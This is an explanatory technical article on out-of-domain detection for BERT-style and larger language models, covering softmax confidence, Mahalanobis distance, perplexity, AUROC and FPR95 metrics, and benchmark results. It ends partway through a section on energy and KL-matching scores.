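# Out-of-domain detection with BERT and other transformer language models

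## What out-of-domain detection is and what BERT offers to measure

Out-of-domain (OOD) detection identifies inputs unlike a model's training data, so that the system can decline them or pass them to a person. Many of the methods come from image recognition. Researchers study how well they work for language models such as BERT, which Google published in 2018, and the larger text generators that followed.

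Suppose a bank's chatbot uses a classifier to sort every message into one of fifteen classes, each for something a customer may want, such as a transfer or an account balance. The classifier is trained on a hundred example messages per class. If a customer types "how are my sports teams doing", the classifier still assigns the message to one of the fifteen classes, although none of them fits. This query comes from a dataset described in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019).

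The classifier will still name a banking service. Near the end it computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{15}$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities are always positive and add up to 1. Some class must rank highest, and there is no output for "none of these". The probabilities also depend only on the differences between the logits, not on their overall level. In a model with three classes, logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and logits of 2, 0 and −2 give the same probabilities.

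One way to detect out-of-domain queries is to add a class for them. Larson and colleagues did this with a 150-class system, using 100 out-of-scope queries as training examples for the new class. BERT then classified 96.9% of in-scope queries correctly but recognised only 40.3% of out-of-scope ones. With 250 training examples, it recognised 59.2%. Out-of-scope queries have no common pattern to learn, and a few hundred examples cover very little of their range. Good examples also take a lot of work to collect. When the team asked crowd workers for out-of-scope queries, only about 69% of the results were out of scope. Most detectors therefore use in-domain data alone.

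That choice has a drawback, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) illustrate in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* with a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. Training produces features that separate cats from dogs, but doesn't favour features that separate animals from aircraft. If the airplane happens to share some dog-like feature, the classifier may confidently label it "dog". They conclude that detecting OOD inputs with a classifier fitted to known classes is misconceived. BERT at least starts from a better position than a classifier trained from scratch, because much of what it computes was learned from text outside the task.

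The fifteen-class chatbot looks dated, but newer systems still need out-of-domain detection. Companies restrict a general-purpose large language model (LLM) to one domain, or run several specialised agents side by side. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) describe the gate that such a system needs to determine whether a request belongs to a given agent or should go elsewhere. Using a larger model does not remove this need, because even extremely large models are limited by their training data and can be confidently wrong on rare cases and in unfamiliar domains (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*).

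### Kinds of unfamiliar input

In-domain data are the examples that define the task: for the bank, its fifteen hundred labelled messages. An OOD input comes from another source, another topic or another set of classes. (Many papers write "out-of-distribution" for the same thing.)

Studies often use three datasets. CLINC150, from Larson and colleagues, contains 22,500 short requests to a digital assistant in 150 classes, or "intents", plus 1,200 requests that fit none of them. 20 Newsgroups contains about 20,000 documents from internet discussion groups, sorted into 20 subjects such as motorcycles and space. SST-2 contains 9,613 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative.

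Far OOD inputs come from a different dataset or domain, as when a newsgroup classifier receives film reviews from SST-2. Near OOD inputs come from the same domain but belong to classes the system wasn't trained on. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023), Liu, Zhan and colleagues give a banking example in which the known class covers transfer requests and the OOD input is "What is in my bank accounts?" The two messages share vocabulary, tone and length. To build a near-OOD test, they took a single domain of CLINC150, such as banking, and treated half of its classes as known and the other half as OOD. Each of the ten domains has 15 intents (*Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference*, 2020), so each half has only seven or eight. CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries fall between near and far OOD. They match the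 ordinary queries in style and often in topic, but some, such as a question about sports teams, are unrelated to banking. The dataset is still in use, for instance in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026).

Far and near describe how great the difference is. Another pair of terms, from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), describes what has changed. In a semantic shift, new classes occur: a system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers. In a background shift the classes stay the same while the style or source changes, as when a classifier of film reviews receives book reviews. "Best" and "beautifully" still signal praise, but "movie" has given way to "book". The formal version splits the representation of a text $x$ with label $y$ into two independent parts, $\phi(x) = [\phi_s(x);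 \phi_b(x)]$. The semantic part $\phi_s$ depends on the label and the background part $\phi_b$ does not:

$$p(\phi_b(x) \mid y) = p(\phi_b(x))$$

A shift is semantic if the distribution of $\phi_s$ changes, and a background shift if the distribution of $\phi_b$ does.

Near OOD is close to pure semantic shift, but far OOD usually mixes both kinds of shift and is labelled by whichever seems more prominent. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) classifies the pair of 20 Newsgroups and SST-2 as semantic shift, although SST-2's film reviews differ from newsgroup posts in style and length as well as in subject. A high detection rate on such a pair does not show which difference the detector picked up.

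Rejecting inputs may not be the right response to background shift, because a model can still classify them accurately. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports the accuracy of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT with more pretraining data, after training on SST-2. It correctly labelled 93.8% of SST-2's own test sentences, 92.0% of a set of longer film reviews, and 94.4% of a set of business reviews. A detector that flagged all the business reviews and none of the SST-2 sentences would score perfectly, but most of the answers it discarded would be correct. In other cases accuracy does fall. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another dropped from 90.1% to 67.5% accuracy when the sentences came from a different collection.

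### Familiar to the task or to the model?

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large amount of general text, which makes "unfamiliar" ambiguous. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained their model on books totalling 800 million words and on the 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, which contains plenty about sport. The overlap between pretraining data and supposedly unfamiliar text is far greater for later models. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained Meta's model on up to 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with 67% of the mixture from the web archive CommonCrawl and another 15% from C4, a cleaned-up version of the same source. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes a similar recipe for current models, with curated sources added to a foundation of web text.

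Researchers usually define "in-domain" by the task. Uppaal and colleagues, for example, state in a footnote that in-domain data means the downstream dataset of interest and not the pretraining data. If the term meant text similar to the pretraining data, almost no ordinary English text would count as OOD, and nobody could check the exceptions, because the corpora are so large that it is hard to say precisely what they leave out. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) names this difficulty as a main reason for the scarcity of OOD research on LLMs. Under the task-based definition, the sports question is OOD for the bank's chatbot and in-domain for a sports broadcaster's, even if both run on the same pretrained model. Knowing whether the model has processed such text before is therefore not enough for a detector, which has to compare the message with the bank's own examples.

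### One sentence through a convolutional network

Before BERT, many text classifiers started from word embeddings, a fixed list that assigns each word a vector of numbers, with similar vectors for words used in similar ways. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, fed such vectors into a small convolutional neural network (CNN) whose design is simple enough to follow by hand.

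Take the six words "how are my sports teams doing". Each word becomes a vector of 300 numbers, so the sentence becomes a table with 6 rows and 300 columns. One can treat this table as an image, as *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) observes, and the next step does come from image recognition. The network slides a filter down the table. A filter three words wide has 900 weights $w$. At each position the network multiplies them by the 900 numbers underneath, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and replaces a negative result with zero:

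$$c_i = \max(0,\; w \cdot x_{i:i+2} + b)$$

A filter three words wide fits into a six-word sentence at four positions, so it produces four numbers, and the network keeps only the largest. Kim used 100 filters for each width of three, four and five words, which gives a vector of 300 maxima for a sentence of any length. This vector is the last hidden layer, and a final weight matrix converts it into logits, one for each class.

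Keeping only each filter's highest value in the sentence matters for detection, because the word "sports" can affect the network's output only if a window containing it produces one of those values. Words missing from the embedding list are another weak point, since Kim initialized their vectors randomly.

The same experiments include an example of fine-tuning, which means further training of a pretrained component on the in-domain data. In the original embeddings, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", presumably because the two words occur in the same places in a sentence. After Kim fine-tuned the vectors on SST-2, it was "terrible". Fine-tuning had rearranged the space around sentiment, which is what the SST-2 labels mark. This plainly improves classification, but it is much less obvious whether it helps to detect texts that have nothing to do with sentiment.

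### The same sentence through BERT

BERT first splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces, so a rare word becomes several pieces instead of a random vector. The six words here are common enough to stay whole. BERT adds a classification token (CLS) at the front and a separator at the end, which makes eight tokens. Each token starts as the sum of three vectors, which represent the token, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second text of a pair.

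BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, then applies twelve layers. In each layer, attention computes a new vector for every token as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves. A small network then transforms each vector separately. Each layer outputs one vector of 768 numbers per token, and these vectors are the hidden activations. From the first layer on, the vector for "teams" differs between "sports teams" and "teams in our office", whereas a word-embedding list gives the word the same vector regardless of context.

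During pretraining, Devlin and colleagues hid some of the tokens and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides. They also trained it to tell from the CLS vector whether one passage really followed another. To make a classifier, they attached a head to the last layer's CLS vector. The head is a table of weights with 768 numbers per class, or 11,520 for the fifteen-class bank. Fine-tuning adjusts both these new weights and the 110 million parameters already in the model. It takes much less computation than pretraining, at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors for any result in the paper.

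A detector needs one vector that represents the whole text. After fine-tuning, the CLS vector is the natural candidate because the head depends on it. Before fine-tuning, Devlin and colleagues warn, it is not a meaningful sentence representation, because it has only been used to predict whether two passages belong together. The common alternative is to average all the tokens' vectors, but different texts can have the same average. For example, if each token had a single number instead of a vector, a text with the values −1 and 1 would have the same average as a text with the values 0 and 0. For this sort of reason, the detector in *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond simple averages and uses information from the individual tokens.

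### Where a detector can read

There are three places to take measurements.

The logits, or the softmax probabilities computed from them, are the easiest to get. They give the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, where a low value for the top class is treated as a sign of OOD input. But the head compresses 768 numbers to fifteen, so the CLS vector can move in at least 753 independent directions without changing any logit. If the difference between banking and sport lies along those directions, no score computed from the logits can detect it.

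The last hidden layer, which many papers call the penultimate layer because they count the output as the last, still contains those directions. A detector can use this layer to measure how far a new message lies from the in-domain ones, for example with the Mahalanobis distance, which scales the distance in each direction by the data's spread in that direction. But it cannot recover information the network has already dropped. Li and colleagues note that if in-domain and OOD inputs have the same features, both kinds of score fail, because the logits are a function of the features.

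The detector can also use the output of every layer, which for BERT-base means twelve vectors per token instead of one. Earlier layers may contain information that is lost by the last layer, but using them produces many more numbers and requires a way to combine them.

BERT and RoBERTa are encoders. Their attention runs in both directions, so every token's vector can draw on the entire sentence. LLaMA is a decoder, which generates text from left to right, so each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. For the sports question, the vector of "how" depends on "how" alone (and any marker that opens the text), and only the vector of "doing" can reflect all six words. Because an opening token like BERT's CLS would be useless as a summary in LLaMA, Liu and colleagues used the last token's vector instead. This choice is debatable, because the last token's activations serve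 to predict the next word, which is a different task from summarizing the text. Shaheen and Mendelson, who read activations at every layer, got a steadier signal by averaging over tokens.

A decoder also has no classification head. Its output layer assigns a logit to every token in the vocabulary, so anyone who wants class probabilities has to derive them from the tokens that spell the class names. The LLaMA models also have far more hidden-layer numbers to measure than BERT. The smallest LLaMA has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token in each, and the largest has 80 layers with 8,192. The largest therefore produces 655,360 numbers for one token, compared with 9,216 in BERT-base.

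### From a score to a decision

The procedure is much the same whatever a detector measures. The builders pass in-domain examples through the network and fit a score to the results, for example by recording where their vectors lie. The score $d(x)$ assigns one number to any new text $x$, and a higher number means the text is less familiar. The builders then choose a threshold $\theta$ and reject the text if $d(x) \geq \theta$, otherwise they accept it. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) give this rule in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. Some papers reverse the sign so that high scores mean familiar, which can confuse readers but doesn't change the method.

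The bank can choose the threshold without OOD examples. It can set aside 1,000 ordinary messages that were not used in training, sort them by score, and put the threshold just above the 950th. About 95% of future banking messages should then pass, as long as customers keep writing the same way. The bank would need to test with OOD examples to find out how many sports questions also pass.

Researchers usually summarise such a test with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-domain inputs wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-domain input. Suppose four in-domain messages have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four OOD messages have scores of 4, 5, 7 and 8. The OOD message scores higher in 14 of the 16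 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

| OOD score | In-domain scores below it | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4 |

Fourteen of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. A perfect detector reaches 1 and random scores give 0.5. Real detectors sometimes score near 0.5. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, used pictures of dogs as the OOD inputs, and got an AUROC of 0.537 from the Mahalanobis distance. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and the two overlapped heavily in its hidden activations.

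AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs accepted at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of in-domain inputs. Lower is better. Four in-domain messages are too few to set a 95% threshold, but the example still works if the threshold has to accept all four. It must then be above 6, which lets through the OOD messages with scores of 4 and 5. The false positive rate is therefore 50%, which is poor even though the detector's AUROC seemed respectable.

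Some papers swap the roles: they set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of in-domain inputs wrongly flagged. In the small example, catching all four OOD messages takes a threshold of 4, which wrongly flags one of the four in-domain messages, or 25%. Papers do not name the two versions consistently. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, use "FAR95" for the swapped version, while Liu and colleagues use "FAR@95" for the share of OOD inputs accepted. Podolskiy and colleagues report both, and their results for a CNN on CLINC150 show that the choice can reverse a ranking. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-domain queries, softmax probability let through 24.4% of OOD queries and Mahalanobis distance 27.8%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD queries, softmax probability wrongly flagged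 26.4% of in-domain queries and Mahalanobis distance 16.4%. The first gap is 3.4 points, only a little more than the 2.8 points by which the softmax figure varied between runs. The second is 10 points, against a variation of 4.0. AUROC does not have this problem, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) show in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, because relabelling the classes and reversing the scores leaves every pair in the same order.

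Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose the bank's chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are OOD, and its detector has an FPR95 of 10%, which would be a good result on many benchmarks. The detector catches 90 of the 100 but also flags 5% of the 9,900 ordinary messages, which is 495 false alarms. Fewer than one in six of the 585 flagged messages are OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other, and they report a second measure that depends on the proportions.

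This effect tends to be hard to see in benchmarks, because OOD inputs are common in them. CLINC150's test set has 4,500 ordinary queries and 1,000 out-of-scope ones. The same detector would catch 900 of the out-of-scope queries and raise 225 false alarms, so 80% of its flags would be correct.

The importance of false alarms depends on what happens when a question is flagged. Larson and colleagues consider them the milder error, because the customer only sees a request to try again or a note on what the system can do, whereas a missed sports question gets a completely wrong answer. On that view, 495 needless requests to rephrase may be acceptable if the system also catches 90 out-of-domain questions. If every flagged question goes to a member of staff, that is probably too many false alarms, and the bank would do better to raise the threshold and let more out-of-domain questions through.

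## Softmax confidence in BERT, convolutional and recurrent classifiers

The simplest OOD score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), with a minus sign in front so that a higher score means a less familiar text:

$$d_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k = -\max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a film-review classifier with two classes, positive and negative, computes logits of 4 and 0 for some sentence. The MSP is $e^4/(e^4+e^0) = 54.6/55.6$, or about 0.98. With two classes the formula reduces to

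$$\max_k p_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|z_1-z_2|}}$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a two-class classifier is never below 0.5, because equal logits give 0.5 and any gap between them gives more. Large gaps all give values close to 1. A gap of 4 gives 0.982 and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997. A detector for such a classifier often has to work with differences in the third decimal place.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a baseline in 2016. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the baseline as still "nontrivial to surpass". Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that MSP is a poor direct measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91%. Detection can work even when all the probabilities are too high,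 because it depends only on their order. Most real digits scored higher than the noise, so the detector still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for such inflated probabilities, divides all the logits by a single number $T$, fitted on held-out examples, before applying the softmax. With $T = 2$, logits of 4 and 0 become 2 and 0, and the MSP drops from 0.98 to 0.88. In a two-class classifier this cannot help detection, because the gap between the two logits shrinks by the same factor for every text, so the texts stay in the same order when ranked by MSP. With more classes the order can change, because a higher temperature gives more weight to the lower-ranked classes. The gain in one recent image benchmark is small. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists an average AUROC of 0.816 for plain MSP, 0.834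 with temperature scaling and 0.840 for the energy score, which uses the overall level of the logits.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also ran the first tests on text, with small classifiers from before BERT. One was trained on 15 of the subjects in 20 Newsgroups and detected posts on the other five with an AUROC of 0.75. Another, trained on 40 subjects of Reuters news stories, reached 0.95 on 12 new subjects. A linear classifier over averaged word vectors, trained on full-length film reviews from IMDB, reached 0.94 on review snippets by professional critics. The lowest score came from a recurrent network trained to label each word of the *Wall Street Journal* with its part of speech. It reached 0.80 on words from tweets but only 0.61 on words from blogs, which are closer to newspaper style. Its average top probability on the blogs was 93%.

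### Film-review classifiers on other kinds of text

Hendrycks and colleagues repeated the exercise with pretrained transformers in 2020. They trained eleven classifiers on SST-2 and recorded the MSP for its test sentences and for texts from five other datasets, which the classifiers had not seen in training. These texts were posts from 20 Newsgroups, English sentences from the translation benchmark WMT16, image captions from Multi30K, and sentence pairs from RTE and SNLI, which test whether one sentence follows from another. They joined each pair into one text.

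The simplest classifier, a bag of words, ignores word order. Two others average a text's word vectors, taken from word2vec and GloVe. A CNN and an LSTM also use these vectors. The LSTM is a recurrent network that reads the words in order and updates a vector after each one. The pretrained transformers are BERT in two sizes, the large version of RoBERTa, and DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT. ALBERT, another smaller version of BERT, appears in the paper's accuracy experiments but not in its detection tables.

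The paper uses the swapped version of FAR95, which is the share of film sentences wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD texts. Lower is better, and random guessing would score 95%.

| Classifier | Accuracy on SST-2 | Mean FAR95 | Mean AUROC | AUROC on 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6% | 88.4% | 0.542 | 0.17 |
| Average, word2vec | 81.4% | 86.2% | 0.518 | 0.19 |
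| Average, GloVe | 80.3% | 76.9% | 0.645 | 0.30 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5% | 92.2% | 0.493 | 0.44 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4% | 85.4% | 0.604 | 0.59 |
| CNN, word2vec | 85.3% | 66.9% | 0.695 | 0.74 |
| CNN, GloVe | 84.8% | 63.1% | 0.725 | 0.64 |
| DistilBERT | not given | 42.5% | 0.831 | 0.82 |
| BERT Base | 91.9% | 33.0% | 0.881 | 0.83 |
| BERT Large | 93.6% | 30.5% | 0.884 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa Large | 95.6% | 43.0% | 0.887 | 0.90 |

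The bag-of-words classifier's AUROC of 0.17 on 20 Newsgroups is far worse than chance. It means that the newsgroup post got a higher MSP than the film sentence in 83% of pairs. To catch 95% of the posts, the detector would have to flag every film sentence. Reversing the score wouldn't fix this, because the same classifier scored 0.77 on the Multi30K captions, which reversal would lower to 0.23.

This is hard to reconcile with the 0.94 that averaged word vectors achieved on film snippets a few years earlier. Text length may partly explain the difference. In the earlier test, the in-domain texts were long and the OOD texts short, whereas newsgroup posts are mostly longer than SST-2's single sentences. A bag-of-words model can accumulate more evidence for one class from a long text, whatever the text is about. Neither paper tested this explanation.

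Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that older models are often near or below chance. This matches the results for the bag-of-words, averaging and LSTM models. The CNNs did clearly better, with false alarm rates between 56% and 75% on all five datasets, but still much worse than BERT.

The transformers beat chance everywhere. Their worst result was RoBERTa's false alarm rate of 65% on WMT16. But they did not separate the two groups cleanly, and even BERT Base would have to flag a third of the film sentences to catch 95% of the OOD texts. RoBERTa has the best average AUROC in the table but more false alarms than either size of BERT. On the Multi30K captions, its AUROC was slightly lower than BERT Base's (0.89 against 0.93), but its false alarm rate was much higher (61% against 22%). FAR95 depends heavily on the OOD texts with the highest MSP. If slightly more than 5% of the captions get an MSP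 near 1, the threshold has to be near 1 too, and many film sentences fall below it.

### Why the transformers did better

Across the whole table, accuracy and AUROC rise together, but a more accurate classifier is not always a better detector. The word2vec LSTM was more accurate than the word2vec CNN, 87.5% to 85.3%, but its detection was at chance, while the CNN's AUROC was 0.695. RoBERTa was two points more accurate than BERT Large, with almost the same AUROC and more false alarms. Image models show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues plotted the AUROC of MSP against accuracy for 54 image models and found a nearly linear relation among the weaker ones. Above about 75% accuracy, the results scattered and the pretraining data mattered more.

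The amount of pretraining data doesn't explain the gap by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that GloVe's vectors were trained on roughly 840 billion tokens and BERT on roughly 3 billion, yet BERT is by far the better detector. This comparison understates the effect of data a little, because GloVe compresses its data into one fixed vector per word and the layers above the vectors are trained only on SST-2, whereas BERT's pretraining sets the weights of every layer. Better word vectors did help somewhat, since GloVe beat word2vec in all three architectures.

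Another possible explanation is the diversity of the pretraining data. RoBERTa was pretrained on a larger and more varied collection than BERT, and its accuracy holds up better on unfamiliar film reviews. The evidence that this diversity helps detection is thin, because the two models have nearly the same AUROC. Li and colleagues describe a more specific way broad data can help. Some image models' detection scores jumped when their pretraining set included images from the same collection as the OOD test images. Something similar may have happened here, since Wikipedia, part of BERT's pretraining data, covers most of the newsgroup subjects.

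Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest self-supervised training, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting hidden parts of it. They cite gains from such training in computer vision. But word2vec and GloVe also learn from unlabelled text, so self-supervision cannot be the only difference between them and BERT.

Training BERT from random initial weights on SST-2 alone would show how much of the gain comes from pretraining and how much from the architecture, but this experiment is missing. For image classifiers, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch and found that pretraining improved OOD detection even where accuracy hardly changed. That makes pretraining the most likely explanation for BERT too, but it does not show which property of pretraining is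 responsible.

### Confidence compared with perplexity

A classifier's confidence is one way to judge a text. Another is to ask how probable the text itself is, using a language model fitted to the in-domain data. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He compared the two on 14 pairs of datasets. For confidence they fine-tuned RoBERTa Base and took the MSP. For probability they fine-tuned GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI of about the same size, and computed its perplexity on a text of $T$ tokens:

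$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

If GPT-2 gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and text with less probable tokens has a higher perplexity. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens, $T$, is essential. With long IMDB reviews as in-domain data and short SST-2 sentences as OOD inputs, using the total log probability instead reduced the AUROC to nearly 0, because a sum over a whole paragraph is almost always lower than a sum over one sentence.

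Which score wins depends on the kind of shift. Confidence won on both semantic shifts, where new classes occur:

| In-domain data | OOD inputs | Shift | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories | 36 other categories | semantic | 0.789 | 0.602 |
| Four DBPedia classes | Ten other classes | semantic | 0.888 | 0.754 |
| SST-2 film reviews | Yelp business reviews | background | 0.575 | 0.987 |
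| SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | background | 0.662 | 0.979 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | MNLI sentence pairs | background | 0.756 | 0.967 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | RTE sentence pairs | background | 0.765 | 0.680 |

DBPedia is a set of Wikipedia texts sorted by type of subject, and MNLI is a counterpart to SNLI drawn from several genres. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, all but the last row of the table. The semantic result comes from only two pairs, and it reverses for DBPedia under FAR95, where perplexity gives fewer false alarms.

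A short derivation shows why confidence is so poor at detecting background shift. Split the text's representation into a semantic part $\phi_s$ and a background part $\phi_b$, as in the definitions of the two shifts. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_b \mid y)\,p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)$$

By definition the background does not depend on the label, so $p(\phi_b \mid y)$ is the same for every class and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore contains no information about the background. But perplexity depends on every token, including those unrelated to the label.

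RoBERTa's confidence depends slightly on background features. The larger RoBERTa closed much of the gap to GPT-2 on IMDB and Yelp, perhaps because its representation includes more of these features. But when Arora and colleagues trained on one genre of MNLI and tested on another, the AUROC of MSP stayed between 0.45 and 0.59 for all 20 combinations of genres, while that of perplexity ranged from 0.61 to 0.93. The classifiers were about as accurate on the new genres as on their own, so high confidence was appropriate there. For example, a classifier trained on travel writing labelled 86.7% of its own genre correctly and 87.4% of government texts.

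This probably also explains why RoBERTa Large had an AUROC of 0.92 for SNLI in the earlier experiments with SST-2, while RoBERTa Base had only 0.575 for Yelp. SNLI consists of image captions, which rarely contain the praise or criticism that a sentiment classifier relies on, whereas Yelp's business reviews are full of both.

Li and colleagues point out that MSP measures uncertainty about which label is right, not unfamiliarity. Familiar inputs can therefore get a low MSP, as an ordinary film review with a mixed verdict does. In their image experiments, familiar photographs that fitted several labels were hard to tell from photographs of new classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Unfamiliar inputs can also get a high MSP. Li and colleagues tested BART, a pretrained transformer from Meta, after training on MNLI. With the threshold set to accept 95% of MNLI pairs, MSP also accepted 95.6%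 of SNLI pairs, which is no better than chance.

The SNLI figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because SNLI has the same task and labels as MNLI, and Arora and colleagues' MNLI classifier labelled 80.4% of it correctly. QNLI, whose pairs come from a question-answering dataset, is a fairer test. MSP accepted most of those pairs, 83% according to Li and colleagues' results table and more than 92% according to their main text.

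Perplexity does poorly on repetitive text. Arora and colleagues tested both scores on sets built to expose flaws in MNLI classifiers. One set appends "and true is true" five times to the first sentence of each pair. The phrase becomes highly predictable after its first occurrence, so the average probability per token rises and the AUROC of perplexity falls to 0.196. On pairs that repeat a sentence with one word replaced by its opposite, it falls to 0.045. MSP scores 0.516 and 0.553 on these two sets, barely above chance. Both methods also struggle with film reviews that people minimally edited to reverse the verdict, where MSP scores 0.637 and perplexity 0.535. These edits change almost nothing except the correct label, so it is debatable whether a detector should flag the reviews at all.

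### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

MSP-style confidence in BERT does no better in newer measurements than in older ones. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025), a BERT Base fine-tuned on SST-2 had an average AUROC of 0.702 and accepted 70.6% of OOD texts at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-domain ones. The BERT Base of 2020 was about as accurate and had an average AUROC of 0.881, but the OOD texts were different. The 2025 texts included sentiment data from domains other than film, which is background shift, where confidence should do badly.

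The same paper improved the result by combining three copies of the network, each with half its attention heads removed. The heads were chosen by switching them off one at a time and measuring how well MSP then separated in-domain from OOD examples. The combination reached an AUROC of 0.776 and accepted 55.1% of OOD texts. Unlike plain MSP, this method needs OOD examples to select the heads.

Two-class classifiers produce extreme probabilities even on unfamiliar text. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested a classifier fine-tuned to distinguish human from machine writing. On 10,000 samples from ten domains absent from its training data, the classifier gave its preferred class a probability of at least 0.95 in 99.4% of cases. Rejecting every sample below 0.95 would therefore catch only about 60 of the 10,000. A threshold much closer to 1 might work better if texts from the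 training domains have even higher probabilities.

Scores that use more than the softmax output often do better when the domain or language changes. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) applied a classifier based on multilingual BERT to new domains and languages and compared several ways to rank its predictions by reliability. Older outlier-detection methods often ranked them best. A score that combines softmax probability with Mahalanobis distance also ranked them consistently well, but its values were poorly calibrated.

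For a new system, prompting a large language model with the list of classes may be a practical alternative. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 the 150 intents of CLINC150 and let it answer "out of scope". Claude caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope queries without any training examples. RoBERTa, fine-tuned with an out-of-scope class instead of using a confidence threshold, caught 58.1%. RoBERTa was more accurate on ordinary queries (96.0% versus 89.2%) and took 2.4 milliseconds per query, while Claude took about a second.

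## Eight detection methods from image recognition tested on RoBERTa

Researchers in image recognition have proposed many scores that aim to improve on MSP. Several can be added to an existing classifier without retraining or OOD examples. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) compares seven of these scores with MSP on fine-tuned RoBERTa Base models in 20 tests. The best two, k-nearest-neighbour distance and ViM, use the position of a text's hidden activations relative to the in-domain data. ReAct and DICE, which alter the network's last step before scoring, had worked well on images, but on RoBERTa ReAct made almost no difference and DICE made detection much worse.

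### Energy, KL-matching and GradNorm

The energy score adds up the exponentials of all the logits and takes the logarithm. With a minus sign, a higher score again means a less familiar text:

$$d_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Unlike the softmax probabilities, the energy score depends on the overall level of the logits. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 2, 0 and −2, but their energy scores are −5.14 and −2.14, so a text with the second set of logits counts as less familiar. The largest logit largely determines the score, so a text looks familiar if it strongly activates the features of at least one class.

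KL-matching compares a text's probabilities with a template for each class. The template $\bar p^{(k)}$ is the average of the probabilities for in-domain texts of class $k$, and the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, from the closest template:

$$d_{\text{KLM}}(x) = \min_k \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{\bar p^{(k)}_j}$$

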